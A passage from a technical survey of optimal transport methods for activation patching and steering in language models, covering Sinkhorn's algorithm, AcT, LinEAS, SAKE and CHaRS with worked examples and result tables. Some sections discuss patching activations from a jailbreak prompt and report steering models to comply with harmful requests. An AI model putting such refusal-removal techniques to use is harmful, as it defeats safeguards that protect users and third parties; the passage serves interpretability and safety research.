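$$r_i = \frac{1}{a_i} \sum_{j} P_{ij}\, s_j.$$

The alignment matrix is therefore $A_{ij} = P_{ij}/a_i$. Each row sums to 1 and gives the weights for an average. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) uses the same kind of average to move clusters of states from one large collection of texts towards another.

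The column totals have a simple consequence. Multiplying each $r_i$ by its mass and adding up gives

$$\sum_i a_i\, r_i = \sum_j b_j\, s_j.$$

If the tokens within each prompt have equal mass, the transferred states have the same average as the source states. Mean broadcasting puts that average at every position, while transport gives different positions different states.

### The toy case

In the toy case, each of the two source tokens has a mass of 1/2 and each of the three target tokens has a mass of 1/3. With squared distance as the cost, the cheapest coupling is:

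| Target state | Cost from (2, 0) | Cost from (0, 2) | Mass from (2, 0) | Mass from (0, 2) | Transferred state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 5 | 1/3 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 2.12 | 2.92 | 1/6 | 1/6 | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | (0, 2) |

The first and third target tokens each receive their full mass of 1/3 from the source token that best matches them. This leaves a mass of 1/6 in each source token, and both remainders must go to the middle target token.

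Resampling by index gave the same three states only because of the order of the source tokens. If those tokens swapped places, resampling would send (0, 2) to the first target position, while transport would still send (2, 0).

The column totals can keep a position from receiving a mixture that matches its own state, as happens at the middle position. Its state, (0.6, 0.4), is closer to the first source state, and the softmax gave it (1.20, 0.80), which points in almost the same direction. Transport gives it an even mixture, (1, 1), because no more of the first source state is available. It would receive the same mixture even if its own state were (0.9, 0.1).

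The problem is worse when a source state matches none of the target tokens well. Suppose all three target states are (1, 0). The source state (0, 2) matches all of them poorly, but its column must still add up to 1/2, so half the transferred mass comes from it. A softmax over dot products at a temperature of 1 would give it 12% of the weight.

In this case the three target states are identical, so every allowed coupling has the same cost and the problem has many solutions. One solver might send (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) to the three positions in that order, and another might send them in a different order.

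Forced matching can also disturb positions that need no change. Suppose the source is "The film was not at all good", the target is "The film was good", and each word is one token. Each source token has a mass of 1/7 and each target token 1/4. If each shared word sends all its mass to its counterpart, it supplies 57% of the mass that position receives, and the other 43% has to come from "not", "at" and "all". This transfers some of the activation from "not", which a softmax might leave out, but it also mixes the three extra words' activations into "The", whose state is the same in both prompts.

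### Entropy and Sinkhorn's algorithm

Most applications add a term that favours spreading the mass out:

$$\min_{P} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, C_{ij} + \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,(\log P_{ij} - 1),$$

with the same row and column totals. The added term makes the solution unique. In the example with three identical target states, it divides the mass evenly, so every position receives (1, 1), exactly as in mean broadcasting.

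The solution always has the form $P_{ij} = u_i K_{ij} v_j$, where $K_{ij} = \exp(-C_{ij}/\varepsilon)$. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the multipliers $u_i$ and $v_j$ by correcting the rows and columns in turn:

1. Compute $K_{ij} = \exp(-C_{ij}/\varepsilon)$ for every pair and set every $v_j$ to 1.
2. Correct the rows by setting $u_i = a_i \big/ \sum_j K_{ij} v_j$.
3. Correct the columns by setting $v_j = b_j \big/ \sum_i K_{ij} u_i$.
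4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the multipliers stop changing, then compute $P_{ij} = u_i K_{ij} v_j$.

Correcting the columns slightly upsets the rows, and vice versa, but the errors shrink with each round. One round takes time proportional to $mn$. For a 12-token request and a 300-token jailbreak, the table has only 3,600 entries, so speed matters little for a single pair of prompts. It matters more in training, where the calculation runs for every example.

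The setting $\varepsilon$ acts like the temperature of a softmax. A small value gives nearly the same plan as the original problem, while a large value gives a plan close to $P_{ij} = a_i b_j$, in which every target token receives the same average of the source states.

The right value of $\varepsilon$ depends on the scale of the costs. Arase, Bao and Yokoi (2023), in *Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Unbalanced Word Alignment*, rescale all costs to between 0 and 1 and then use $\varepsilon = 0.1$ throughout. They found $\varepsilon$ hard to tune without this step. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Multimodal Emotion Language Models Larger Than 1B Parameters?*, argue that the plan becomes sensitive to $\varepsilon$ with only 50 to 100 tokens to match, and many prompts are shorter than that.

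### How transport differs from attention

Step 2 of the algorithm divides each row by its total. When every $v_j$ is still 1, this is a softmax over $-C_{ij}/\varepsilon$, apart from the factor $a_i$. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (Lian, 2026) therefore describes softmax attention as the first half-iteration of Sinkhorn's algorithm. Softmax attention is also the exact solution of the entropy-regularised problem without the constraint on column totals. If both methods use the same scores, the only difference is that optimal transport also constrains how much each source token supplies.

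The toy case shows how much difference this makes. With the negative dot product as the cost and $\varepsilon = 1$, the weights on the first source state are:

| | Softmax | Sinkhorn, $\varepsilon = 1$ | Transport without entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target token 1 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Target token 2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Target token 3 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

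The softmax already uses the two source states almost equally, so the column totals change little. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to zero has a larger effect. Comparing a soft attention method with a sharp transport plan would therefore mix the effect of the column totals with that of $\varepsilon$. To isolate the effect of the column totals, an experimenter should keep $\varepsilon$ and the scores fixed.

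The column totals matter more when many target tokens prefer the same source token. The multiplier $v_j$ then falls, which lowers that source token's score in every row. Lian also considers versions between the two extremes, in which step 3 becomes

$$v_j = \Big(b_j \big/ \textstyle\sum_i K_{ij} u_i\Big)^{\rho}.$$

Setting $\rho = 0$ gives a softmax and $\rho = 1$ gives full transport. Values in between replace the strict column totals with a penalty for missing them. When all three target states are (1, 0), the weight on the suitable source state is 0.88 at $\rho = 0$, 0.73 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.50 at $\rho = 1$. An experimenter could vary $\rho$ to test whether a result depends on balanced source use. Lian studied this setting for attention within a single sequence with a causal mask, not for transfer between two prompts.

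### Leaving some tokens unmatched

Partial transport moves only part of the mass. It replaces the strict totals with upper limits and fixes the total amount $\mu$ that moves:

$$\sum_{j} P_{ij} \le a_i, \qquad \sum_{i} P_{ij} \le b_j, \qquad \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} = \mu.$$

Unbalanced transport instead allows any totals but penalises departures from the intended masses. In both versions some target tokens receive less than their full mass. A natural way to fill the gap in a patch is with the target's own state:

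$$r_i = \frac{1}{a_i}\Big[\sum_j P_{ij}\, s_j + \Big(a_i - \sum_j P_{ij}\Big)\, t_i\Big].$$

A target token with no match then stays as it is. HyperDAS gets the same effect from its "no intervention" column. In the example with three identical target states, setting $\mu = 1/2$ lets transport use all of (2, 0) and none of (0, 2). If the three positions share (2, 0) equally, each becomes (1.5, 0).

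Arase and colleagues measured how much this flexibility helps with a task where the right answer is known. They matched words between pairs of English sentences and compared the results with alignments made by people. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and rewards both correct pairs and correctly unmatched words. The percentages in the column headings show how many words had no counterpart:

| Method | MSR-RTE (63.8%) | Newsela (33.3%) | Wiki (8.3%) |
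|---|---|---|---|
| Strict totals | 20.6 | 41.4 | 66.5 |
| Strict totals, with entropy | 88.8 | 83.7 | 93.9 |
| Partial | 89.0 | 77.1 | 94.5 |
| Partial, with entropy | 92.2 | 84.6 | 93.9 |
| Unbalanced, with entropy | 90.2 | 83.1 | 93.8 |
| SimAlign (mutual best matches) | 85.4 | 76.7 | 94.8 |

Strict transport did badly even on Wiki, where few words lacked a counterpart. One reason is probably that sentences of different lengths force words to split, as the middle token did in the toy case, and each split adds an incorrect pair.

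Strict transport looks far better with entropic regularization, but mainly because Arase and colleagues then deleted every entry below a threshold. The remaining table no longer has the required totals, so it isn't really a coupling. An experimenter who used it for patching would have to rescale the rows and decide what to do with empty ones.

MSR-RTE resembles the jailbreak problem because its pairs often consist of a short sentence and a much longer one. Most of the short sentence has a counterpart in the long one, which also contains much that is unmatched. Transport beat SimAlign most clearly on datasets with many unmatched words. SimAlign uses a simpler rule, pairing words that are each other's best match, much as HyperDAS does at test time. On Wiki, SimAlign did slightly better than most forms of transport.

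These scores are probably higher than an experimenter could expect with two separate prompts. Arase and colleagues gave both sentences to BERT together, so each word's state could reflect the other sentence. BERT also has no causal mask. And they tuned the threshold and other settings on sentence pairs that people had aligned, which an activation-patching experiment usually lacks.

*OTTAWA* (2024), a study of translation errors, criticises partial transport for requiring an extensive search for the right settings and for favouring pairs of very similar words. The second criticism could be a serious problem for patching, because partial transport would tend to leave out the source activations that differ most from the target's, and these may be the ones that matter.

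The choice of masses also affects what partial transport does. In the earlier example of a 12-token request and a 300-token jailbreak, the request fills the last 20 tokens of the jailbreak. If the tokens in each prompt have equal masses that add up to 1, those 20 tokens hold only 6.7% of the target mass, so strict transport sends at least 93% of the plain request's mass to the story.

Setting $\mu$ to 6.7% would avoid this, but each source token has a mass of 8.3%, so one source state could fill all 20 positions by itself and the limit on source use would have no effect. Giving every token in both prompts a mass of 1 and moving a total mass of 12 would work better. Every source state would go to the target in full, and the mass transferred would be enough to fill 12 of the 300 target positions.

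### What the masses and costs assume

If every token has equal mass, a comma counts as much as a noun. One alternative is to make a token's mass proportional to the norm of its state. *Language on Demand, Knowledge at Core* (Bu and Feng, 2026) does this in XBridge, a system that connects a language model to a translation model. Bu and Feng base the choice on earlier findings that important words tend to have word vectors with larger norms.

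This assumption is risky for the residual stream, where the first token often has a very large norm. Suppose it has a norm of 100 in both prompts and every other token has a norm of 1. The first token then holds 90% of the mass in a 12-token source prompt but only 25% in a 300-token target prompt. At least 65% of the total mass has to move from the source's first token to other target positions, where it makes up 87% of the mass they receive on average. Leaving the first token out of the calculation avoids the problem.

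*DualAnchor* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses which tokens to include. It matches parts of sign-language videos to words, leaving out punctuation and words with little meaning of their own, and gives the remaining tokens equal masses. Unmatched mass goes to an extra row and column, called dustbins, which have a constant cost. But punctuation can be important in a language model. In Gemma-3-27B, the line break influenced the coming rhyme, and this filter would have removed it.

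The usual costs are squared distance and cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine. With squared distance, the total cost of a coupling is

$$\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\lVert t_i - s_j\rVert^2 = \sum_i a_i \lVert t_i\rVert^2 + \sum_j b_j \lVert s_j\rVert^2 - 2\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, t_i \cdot s_j.$$

The first two terms are the same for every allowed coupling, so minimising squared distance is equivalent to maximising the dot products. Adding the same vector to every source state, or to every target state, therefore does not change the plan. This avoids a problem with softmax matching, where a component shared by all the target states could push every position towards the same source token. These results hold only if both sets of totals must be met exactly, because otherwise the norms affect which tokens go unmatched.

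States with large norms still have more influence because their dot products are larger. Cosine distance weights all tokens equally, but a shared component can then hide the differences between states, so Arase and colleagues first subtract the average vector of the complete dataset. In their tests of matching without training, cosine distance with equal masses consistently performed well. When they trained the model on aligned sentences, they preferred masses based on norms.

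### Word order and the causal mask

Transport treats each prompt as an unordered collection of states. Reordering the source tokens without changing their states would reorder the columns of the plan, but every target token would still receive the same mixture. With fixed word vectors, "dog chased human" and "human chased dog" would match with zero transport cost. A language model's states contain some information about token order, but transport uses it only insofar as it affects the costs.

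Column totals do not help with the lawyer and the author either. Each source noun already supplied one target noun, whether the softmax matched them by word or by role, so transport produces the same matching.

A penalty on distant positions can bring order back in. Arase and colleagues add a term to the cost that compares how far through its sentence each word comes:

$$C_{ij} + \kappa\left(\frac{i}{n} - \frac{j}{m}\right)^2.$$

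Because the positions are fractions, the penalty works for sentences of different lengths. It relies on the assumption that corresponding words come at about the same relative position. That assumption fails for the jailbreak, where the first token of the request is 94% of the way through the target prompt but 8% through the source. The penalty for matching the two tokens is $0.73\kappa$, close to the maximum, even though the match is correct.

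Zheng and colleagues also note that a positional penalty can prevent matches between similar states whose positions have shifted. They trained a small emotion-recognition model to imitate the internal states of a larger one, using several forms of transport as the training signal. The average score over nine benchmarks was 70.61 without imitation, 72.63 with a positional penalty, 73.67 with plain Sinkhorn and 73.63 with unbalanced transport.

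These results are weak evidence about which tokens correspond. The two models processed the same answer, so the fifth state in one belonged to the same token as the fifth state in the other, and matching by position should have been right. The penalty may have lowered the score because looser matching makes a better training signal. The best method in the comparison, which scored 74.16, projects the states onto 200 random directions, sorts the values along each one and compares the sorted lists, so it doesn't produce a table of token pairs.

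The causal mask creates a separate difficulty. Transport can send the last source state, which may contain information about the entire source prompt, to the first target position. Every later target position can then attend to information that would normally be available only at the end. Transport can also send an early source state to a late target position, replacing a state that depended on many tokens with one that depended on few.

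An experimenter might try to prevent the first problem by allowing source token $j$ to supply only target positions $j$ and later. But Lian proves that when the prompts have equal lengths and equal masses, the only coupling this rule allows is to match the tokens position by position. The last source token can supply only the last target position, and it fills that position completely. The second-to-last token can then supply only the second-to-last position, and so on back to the first.

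### Matching by internal distances

Ordinary transport compares source states directly with target states. Gromov-Wasserstein transport compares relationships within each prompt instead. Let $D^{t}_{ii'}$ be the distance between two target tokens and $D^{s}_{jj'}$ the distance between two source tokens. The method minimises

$$\sum_{i,j}\sum_{i',j'} \big|D^{t}_{ii'} - D^{s}_{jj'}\big|\, P_{ij}\, P_{i'j'}$$

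with the same row and column totals. If two source tokens are close together, the method tries to send them to target tokens that are also close together. Seyedi and colleagues recommend it when the two sides lie in different spaces, so that a direct comparison has no meaning. This would apply to states from two different models. States from the same layer of one model are already comparable, so the main reason to use it there would be to preserve structure such as word order.

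On its own, the method can fail to distinguish mirror images. The toy case has only two source tokens, and the distance between them stays the same if they swap places, so the method cannot determine whether (2, 0) belongs at the first target position or the third. Distances measured in token positions have the same problem, since reversing a sentence doesn't change them.

Fused Gromov-Wasserstein transport avoids many of these errors by adding the direct cost back in. *Improving word mover's distance by leveraging self-attention matrix* (Yamagiwa, Yokoi and Shimodaira, 2022) uses it to compare sentences. Ordinary transport was poor at separating sentences with similar words but different meanings, so the paper added BERT's attention weights to describe each sentence's structure. This improved paraphrase detection but left performance on a more general similarity test about the same. In a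 causal model, attention runs only from later tokens to earlier ones, so the attention weights would also distinguish a sentence from its reverse.

The calculation is much harder than for ordinary transport. The objective multiplies entries of the plan by each other, so an algorithm can stop at a plan that no small change improves but that is still far from the best. Seyedi and colleagues therefore start from several plans.

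*Shape-of-You* (Im, Liu and Hong, 2026) matches parts of objects between photographs. It first finds reliable pairs by ordinary transport, then scores every other match by whether it preserves the distances to those pairs, so the problem becomes an ordinary transport problem again. Adding this structure improved the matches by 2.3 to 7.0 percentage points, depending on the type of object. But the method measures distances in three-dimensional space, where the parts of an object have a fairly stable arrangement, whereas a paraphrase can rearrange a sentence much more freely.

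### From alignment to intervention

XBridge is designed around optimal transport but may not use all of it. A language model writes English text, and a translation model reads the same text with a different tokenizer, so the two models produce sequences of states with different lengths. Training makes these sequences more similar using optimal transport with cosine distance.

Bu and Feng write out the full problem with both sets of totals, but drop one set to save computation. Each token on the translation side sends all its mass to the most similar state on the other side, even if other tokens send theirs to the same state. This is nearest-neighbour matching, like a softmax at a very low temperature. Removing this part of the training lowered performance on every benchmark, particularly when the system wrote in languages other than English. This result supports aligning the sequences, but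 not requiring every token to contribute.

*Probabilistic Token Alignment for Large Language Model Fusion* (2025) also deals with different tokenizers. It uses transport to align the predictions of several models so that one model can learn from all of them. DualAnchor, like XBridge and the work of Zheng and colleagues, uses the coupling as a training signal. Zhang and colleagues remove it after training, so it never changes a state when the finished model runs.

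A few searches, all on arXiv, found no paper that uses a coupling between the tokens of two prompts to patch or steer a language model, but such work may exist. The patching studies by Rios-Sialer and colleagues and by Kumar and Ahuja instead use interpolation and resampling to handle different lengths.

The closest approach is *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026), which combines transport with patching but matches different things. It starts with a simple description of how a model might solve a task, then looks for the places inside the model that correspond to each variable in that description. For multiple-choice questions, the variables are the position of the right answer and its letter.

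Chang and colleagues compare a variable with a place in the model by recording how the output changes when each one takes its value from another prompt. The transport cost is the squared distance between the two records, so a low cost means that the two substitutions affect the output similarly. A coupling between variables and places then shows where to intervene. They searched the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B at the last token, and patches chosen this way gave the expected answer 86.1% of the time. A full search with DAS reached 89.6% but took about 510 minutes, compared with 68 for transport. Using transport to choose the layer and DAS to choose the directions within it gave 87.5% in 25 minutes.

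Forced matching was a problem here too, since most layers may be unrelated to a given variable. Chang and colleagues therefore required a match for every variable but not for every layer, which selected better layers than requiring both did.

Optimal transport could in principle match the tokens of two prompts by causal role instead of by the similarity of their states. The experimenter would patch each token separately, record the effect on the output, and pair tokens with similar effects. This would require many more runs of the model than comparing states, and patches at several tokens can interact in ways that patching them one at a time doesn't reveal.

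## Optimal transport between whole collections of prompts

Most steering papers that use optimal transport match two groups of texts, such as toxic and non-toxic comments, rather than the tokens of two prompts. They treat each text as a single point. The result is a map, a function that moves an activation typical of the first group to where the second group's activations lie.

Differences in length cause no difficulty because each prompt is reduced to a vector of the same size before the transport begins. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) introduces Activation Transport (AcT), which averages each text's activations over its tokens. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) does the same in a successor called LinEAS. *SAKE* (Scialanga,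 Laugel and colleagues, 2025) uses only the activations of each prompt's last token.

These methods use no second prompt at run time. The map $T$ takes the state $t_i$ at target position $i$ and returns a proposed state $r_i = T(t_i)$, so no source token has to be matched to a target position. Like mean broadcasting, these methods avoid the alignment problem but lose information about individual tokens through averaging.

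In transport papers, the "source" is the group the map starts from and the "target" is the group it leads to. In activation transfer between prompts, the "source" is the prompt that supplies the activations, so "starting texts" and "desired texts" are less confusing names for the two groups.

### How AcT works

AcT maps each dimension of an activation separately. A joint map over thousands of dimensions would be hard to estimate from a few hundred texts, but a map for one dimension needs little more than a sort. To minimize the total squared distance between paired numbers from two equally large sets, pair the smallest with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on. If $a_1 < a_2$ and $b_1 < b_2$, pairing $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$ instead adds $2(a_2-a_1)(b_2-b_1)$ to the total.

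For each dimension, the method has four steps:

1. Run the model on every text and average the dimension over the text's tokens.
2. Sort the starting values $a$ and the desired values $b$, and pair them by rank.
3. Fit a straight line $T(a) = \omega a + \beta$ to the pairs by least squares.
4. At run time, replace each token's value $a$ with $(1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,T(a)$, where the strength $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1.

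With $a_{(k)}$ and $b_{(k)}$ for the sorted values and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ for their averages, the line is

$$\omega = \frac{\sum_k (a_{(k)}-\bar a)(b_{(k)}-\bar b)}{\sum_k (a_{(k)}-\bar a)^2}, \qquad \beta = \bar b - \omega\,\bar a.$$

Suppose four toxic texts have averages of 4, 0, 6 and 2 in one dimension, and four non-toxic texts have averages of 7, 4, 8 and 5. The group averages are 3 and 6, so $\omega = 14/20 = 0.7$ and $\beta = 6 - 0.7 \times 3 = 3.9$.

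| Starting value | Desired value of the same rank | Fitted line | Shift by the difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3.9 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.3 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 6.7 | 7 |
| 6 | 8 | 8.1 | 9 |

At $\lambda = 0.5$, a value of 2 moves halfway to 5.3 and becomes 3.65.

The AcT paper's formula for $\omega$ differs from the one above because it has the desired values in the denominator. In this example, it would give 14/10 = 1.4, which spreads the values out when it should draw them together. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) gives the version above, which does minimise the squared error.

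When removing a behaviour, AcT changes a value only if it lies within the range of the starting values, here 0 to 6, because the line is less reliable outside that range. AcT has no such limit when adding a behaviour. Rodríguez and colleagues fit the maps one layer at a time, in order, rerunning the model with the earlier maps in place before fitting the next. They get their best results by applying the maps to the outputs of parts inside each layer, such as attention or normalization, rather than to the residual stream.

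### Difference-in-means as a transport map

Fixing $\omega$ at 1 turns AcT into a difference-in-means shift, which Rodríguez and colleagues call Mean-AcT. This shift is an optimal transport map if the two groups meet one condition.

Let $X$ be a state from the starting group and $Y$ the desired state matched with it, and let $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ be the two group means. For any way of matching the groups, the average cost is

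$$E\lVert Y-X\rVert^2 = \lVert \mu_b-\mu_a\rVert^2 + E\big\lVert (Y-X)-(\mu_b-\mu_a)\big\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the same for every matching. The second is zero only if every state moves by the same vector, $\mu_b-\mu_a$. If both groups are Gaussian with equal covariance, moving every starting state by that vector reproduces the desired group exactly, so no other matching can give a smaller sum. The same argument holds for any two groups that differ only by a shift, Gaussian or not.

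If the covariances differ, the shift puts the centre in the right place but leaves the wrong spread around it. For Gaussians with covariances $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_b$, the transport map is

$$T(x) = \mu_b + M(x-\mu_a), \qquad M = \Sigma_a^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_a^{1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_a^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\,\Sigma_a^{-1/2}.$$

Multiplying out gives $M\Sigma_a M = \Sigma_b$, so the moved states have the desired covariance. When the two covariances are equal, $M$ is the identity matrix and the map is just a shift.

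In one dimension, $M$ is the ratio of the standard deviations, which in the example is $\sqrt{10/20} = 0.71$, almost the same as AcT's 0.7. With more dimensions, $M$ also corrects the correlations between them, which AcT does not. If two dimensions rise together in the starting texts and move in opposite directions in the desired texts, but each dimension on its own has the same distribution in both groups, AcT changes nothing.

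### Does matching the spread help?

In AcT's experiments, the fitted slope improved little on a plain shift. Rodríguez and colleagues had two models continue 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic language, and used a classifier to count the toxic continuations. They also scored the models on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions. One baseline, ITI-C, shifts activations along a direction that a linear classifier uses to separate the two groups.

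| Method | Toxic, Gemma2-2B | Toxic, Llama3-8B | TruthfulQA, Gemma2-2B | TruthfulQA, Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17% | 5.80% | 21.05% | 25.46% |
| ActAdd | 3.96% | 5.57% | 23.01% | 26.19% |
| ITI-C | 0.74% | 1.60% | 24.53% | 30.11% |
| Mean-AcT (shift only) | 0.54% | 1.38% | 25.07% | 32.88% |
| Linear-AcT (shift and slope) | 0.56% | 1.35% | 26.00% | 33.22% |

The slope helped more clearly with setting the strength. Rodríguez and colleagues steered Gemma2-2B to write about concepts such as "cloud" or "church". Linear-AcT worked best close to $\lambda = 1$, the theoretically recommended value, where a median of 87% of sentences contained the concept. The plain shift worked best at about $\lambda = 2.5$, so an experimenter would have to search for the right value.

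Matching the spread made a much larger difference in SAKE, which changes the facts a model recalls. For each fact, Scialanga and colleagues collect last-token states from about 100 paraphrases of a prompt such as "The US president is". They collect the desired states from the same paraphrases, each preceded by an instruction that supplies the new answer. They then fit the general Gaussian map and use it to replace the last token's state in the final layer, but only for prompts close to the centre of the starting group.

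They tested 2,000 edits and compared the map with a plain shift and with ROME, which edits the model's weights:

| Method | New fact recalled, GPT2-XL | Recalled from paraphrases, GPT2-XL | New fact recalled, Llama 2 7B | Recalled from paraphrases, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 85.05% | 35.45% | 91.05% | 40.73% |
| SAKE | 97.00% | 84.85% | 97.70% | 82.03% |
| ROME | 99.55% | 73.70% | 99.95% | 68.20% |

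ROME was better at leaving unrelated prompts unaffected in Llama 2 7B (93.48% versus 85.59%). On questions that combine the new fact with another one, such as who the president's son is, SAKE scored much higher than the plain shift in Llama 2 7B (44.3% versus 20.8%) but only slightly higher in GPT2-XL (50.0% versus 47.9%).

One likely reason for the gap on paraphrases is that the desired states for a single fact all lead to the same answer, so they may vary little. The Gaussian map would then pull differently worded prompts together, while a shift leaves them as far apart as before. The plain shift also had a fixed strength, and tuning it might have narrowed the gap. Because 100 paraphrases are far too few to determine the covariance of a state with 1,600 entries, SAKE depends on a regularization setting, which was 50 times larger for Llama 2 7B than for GPT2-XL.

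### Training all the maps together

AcT fits each layer's map without regard to its effect on later layers. LinEAS keeps the straight line for each dimension but trains the lines for all layers at once. In each training step, the model runs on the starting texts with the maps in place, and the loss compares the resulting text averages with those of the desired texts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\text{layers}}\ \sum_{\text{dimensions}}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(u_{(k)}-v_{(k)}\big)^2,$$

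where $u_{(k)}$ and $v_{(k)}$ are the sorted values for the steered starting texts and the unsteered desired texts. This is the squared transport cost in each dimension, added up over the network.

Rodríguez and colleagues tested LinEAS with only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic comments, and again with 1,024 of each. These are the percentages of toxic continuations:

| Method | Qwen-1.5B | Gemma2-2B | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen-7B |
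|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.00 | 4.00 | 4.30 | 3.92 |
| ITI-C, 32 texts per group | 1.87 | 1.17 | 2.83 | 2.97 |
| AcT, 32 texts per group | 1.50 | 1.60 | 2.23 | 2.25 |
| LinEAS, 32 texts per group | 1.07 | 0.73 | 2.30 | 1.88 |
| AcT, 1,024 texts per group | 0.95 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.65 |
| LinEAS, 1,024 texts per group | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.70 | 1.52 |

With 32 texts, LinEAS matched or beat a reinforcement-learning baseline on the two smaller models, even though that baseline used the scoring classifier as its reward. CAA barely changed toxicity when applied at one middle layer, and when applied at all layers it cut Gemma2-2B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 53% to 27%, close to guessing. But CAA's strength was fixed at 1, and a lower setting might have done less damage.

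Part of LinEAS's lead over AcT comes from the type of layer each method acted on. The table uses each method's best type, which was normalization for LinEAS and the attention output for AcT. When both acted on the attention output with 32 texts, LinEAS was better on Qwen-7B, level on Qwen-1.5B and worse on the other two models. On a harder set of prompts, LinEAS was still better on three of the four models. Joint training seems to help most at layers where separate fitting fails. At DeepSeek-7B's normalization layers, for example, AcT raised toxicity to 5.62%, while LinEAS lowered it to 2.30%.

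LinEAS maps also combine better than AcT maps. Rodríguez and colleagues trained separate maps for concepts such as "elephant" and "fishing" on 50 sentences each, then applied two maps one after the other. Both concepts appeared in 19% of Gemma2-2B's sentences with the best version of LinEAS, 1.3% with AcT and 17% when they asked for both in the prompt.

### Concepts with several clusters

A single straight line or Gaussian map assumes that each group forms one cloud of states. Where the states form clusters, Abdullaev and colleagues use a method called CHaRS, which lets the shift depend on the state. They group the last-token states of the starting and desired prompts into clusters with centres $c_i$ and $d_j$, then match the clusters with Sinkhorn's algorithm, which gives a coupling $P$. A state $x$ moves by a weighted average of the shifts between cluster centres:

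$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(x)\,(d_j-c_i), \qquad w_{ij}(x) = \frac{P_{ij}\,k(x,c_i)}{\sum_{p,q}P_{pq}\,k(x,c_p)}.$$

The kernel $k(x,c_i)$ increases as $x$ gets closer to $c_i$, so nearby clusters get the most weight. If the kernel is very wide, the weights reduce to $P_{ij}$ and the sum becomes the ordinary difference in means.

Abdullaev and colleagues tested CHaRS by steering models to answer harmful requests. They fitted the map on 416 harmful and 512 harmless prompts, then measured how often each steered model complied with the remaining 104 harmful ones:

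| Model | Difference in means | CHaRS |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 91.35% | 98.08% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95.19% | 98.08% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 74.04% | 79.81% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89.42% | 95.19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.35% | 95.19% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94.23% | 95.19% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.69% | 89.42% |

The gains are consistent but small, ranging from one extra prompt for Qwen2.5-14B to seven for Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-32B. Neither method preserved general ability well. Gemma2-9B's average on five short benchmarks fell from 71.1 to 51.4 with the plain shift and to 52.3 with CHaRS.

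### Weighting the example texts

AcT and LinEAS give every text the same weight, although some toxic comments are clearer examples of toxicity than others. Dixon and colleagues weight texts by influence, an estimate of how the model's predictions would change if a text counted slightly more in training. For example, a text about giraffes scores high if training on it would raise the probability of "striding giraffe" relative to "soaring cloud" after "she looked out the window and saw an elegant tall". A softmax converts the scores, which differ by layer, into weights.

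Sorting still gives the optimal matching, but a text with more weight now takes up more of the ranking. In the earlier example, suppose the desired values 4, 5, 7 and 8 have weights 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Each starting value has weight 1/4, so 0 matches both 4 and 5, the value 2 matches 7, and both 4 and 6 match 8. The weighted average of the desired values rises from 6 to 6.88, and the slope falls from 0.7 to 0.58.

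Dixon and colleagues first steered two models towards seven everyday concepts:

| Method | Concept present, Gemma-2-2B | MMLU, Gemma-2-2B | Concept present, Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.8% | 54.9% | 3.5% | 55.7% |
| AcT | 70.8% | 46.6% | 25.1% | 43.1% |
| AcT, weighted | 72.1% | 26.7% | 2.9% | 28.9% |
| LinEAS | 54.4% | 49.9% | 28.7% | 49.7% |
| LinEAS, weighted | 58.4% | 48.9% | 42.0% | 41.0% |

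Combining weighting with AcT nearly destroyed both models' general ability. Weighted LinEAS did better, although its gain on Llama-3.2-3B came with a drop of almost 9 points on MMLU.

For reducing toxicity, where the weights applied to the toxic texts instead, weighted LinEAS was clearly better than plain LinEAS. The share of toxic continuations fell from 9.5% to 1.8% in Gemma-2-2B and from 10.1% to 5.2% in Llama-3.2-3B, with no change in MMLU score. On TruthfulQA, weighted AcT beat plain AcT by about 3 points with 32 pairs of examples, but with 1,024 pairs it matched plain AcT on Gemma-2-2B and was 2 points behind it on Llama-3.2-3B.

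### Fitting on averages, applying to tokens

AcT and LinEAS fit their maps on activations averaged over each text but apply them to the activations of single tokens, which vary more. If the activations within a text varied independently, their standard deviation would be $\sqrt{K}$ times that of averages over $K$ tokens, or five times for texts of 25 tokens. Activations within real texts are correlated, so the ratio is probably smaller.

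For a straight line, part of the problem cancels out. Applying the line to every token and then averaging gives the same result as applying it to the average:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(\omega a_j+\beta) = \omega\,\bar a+\beta.$$

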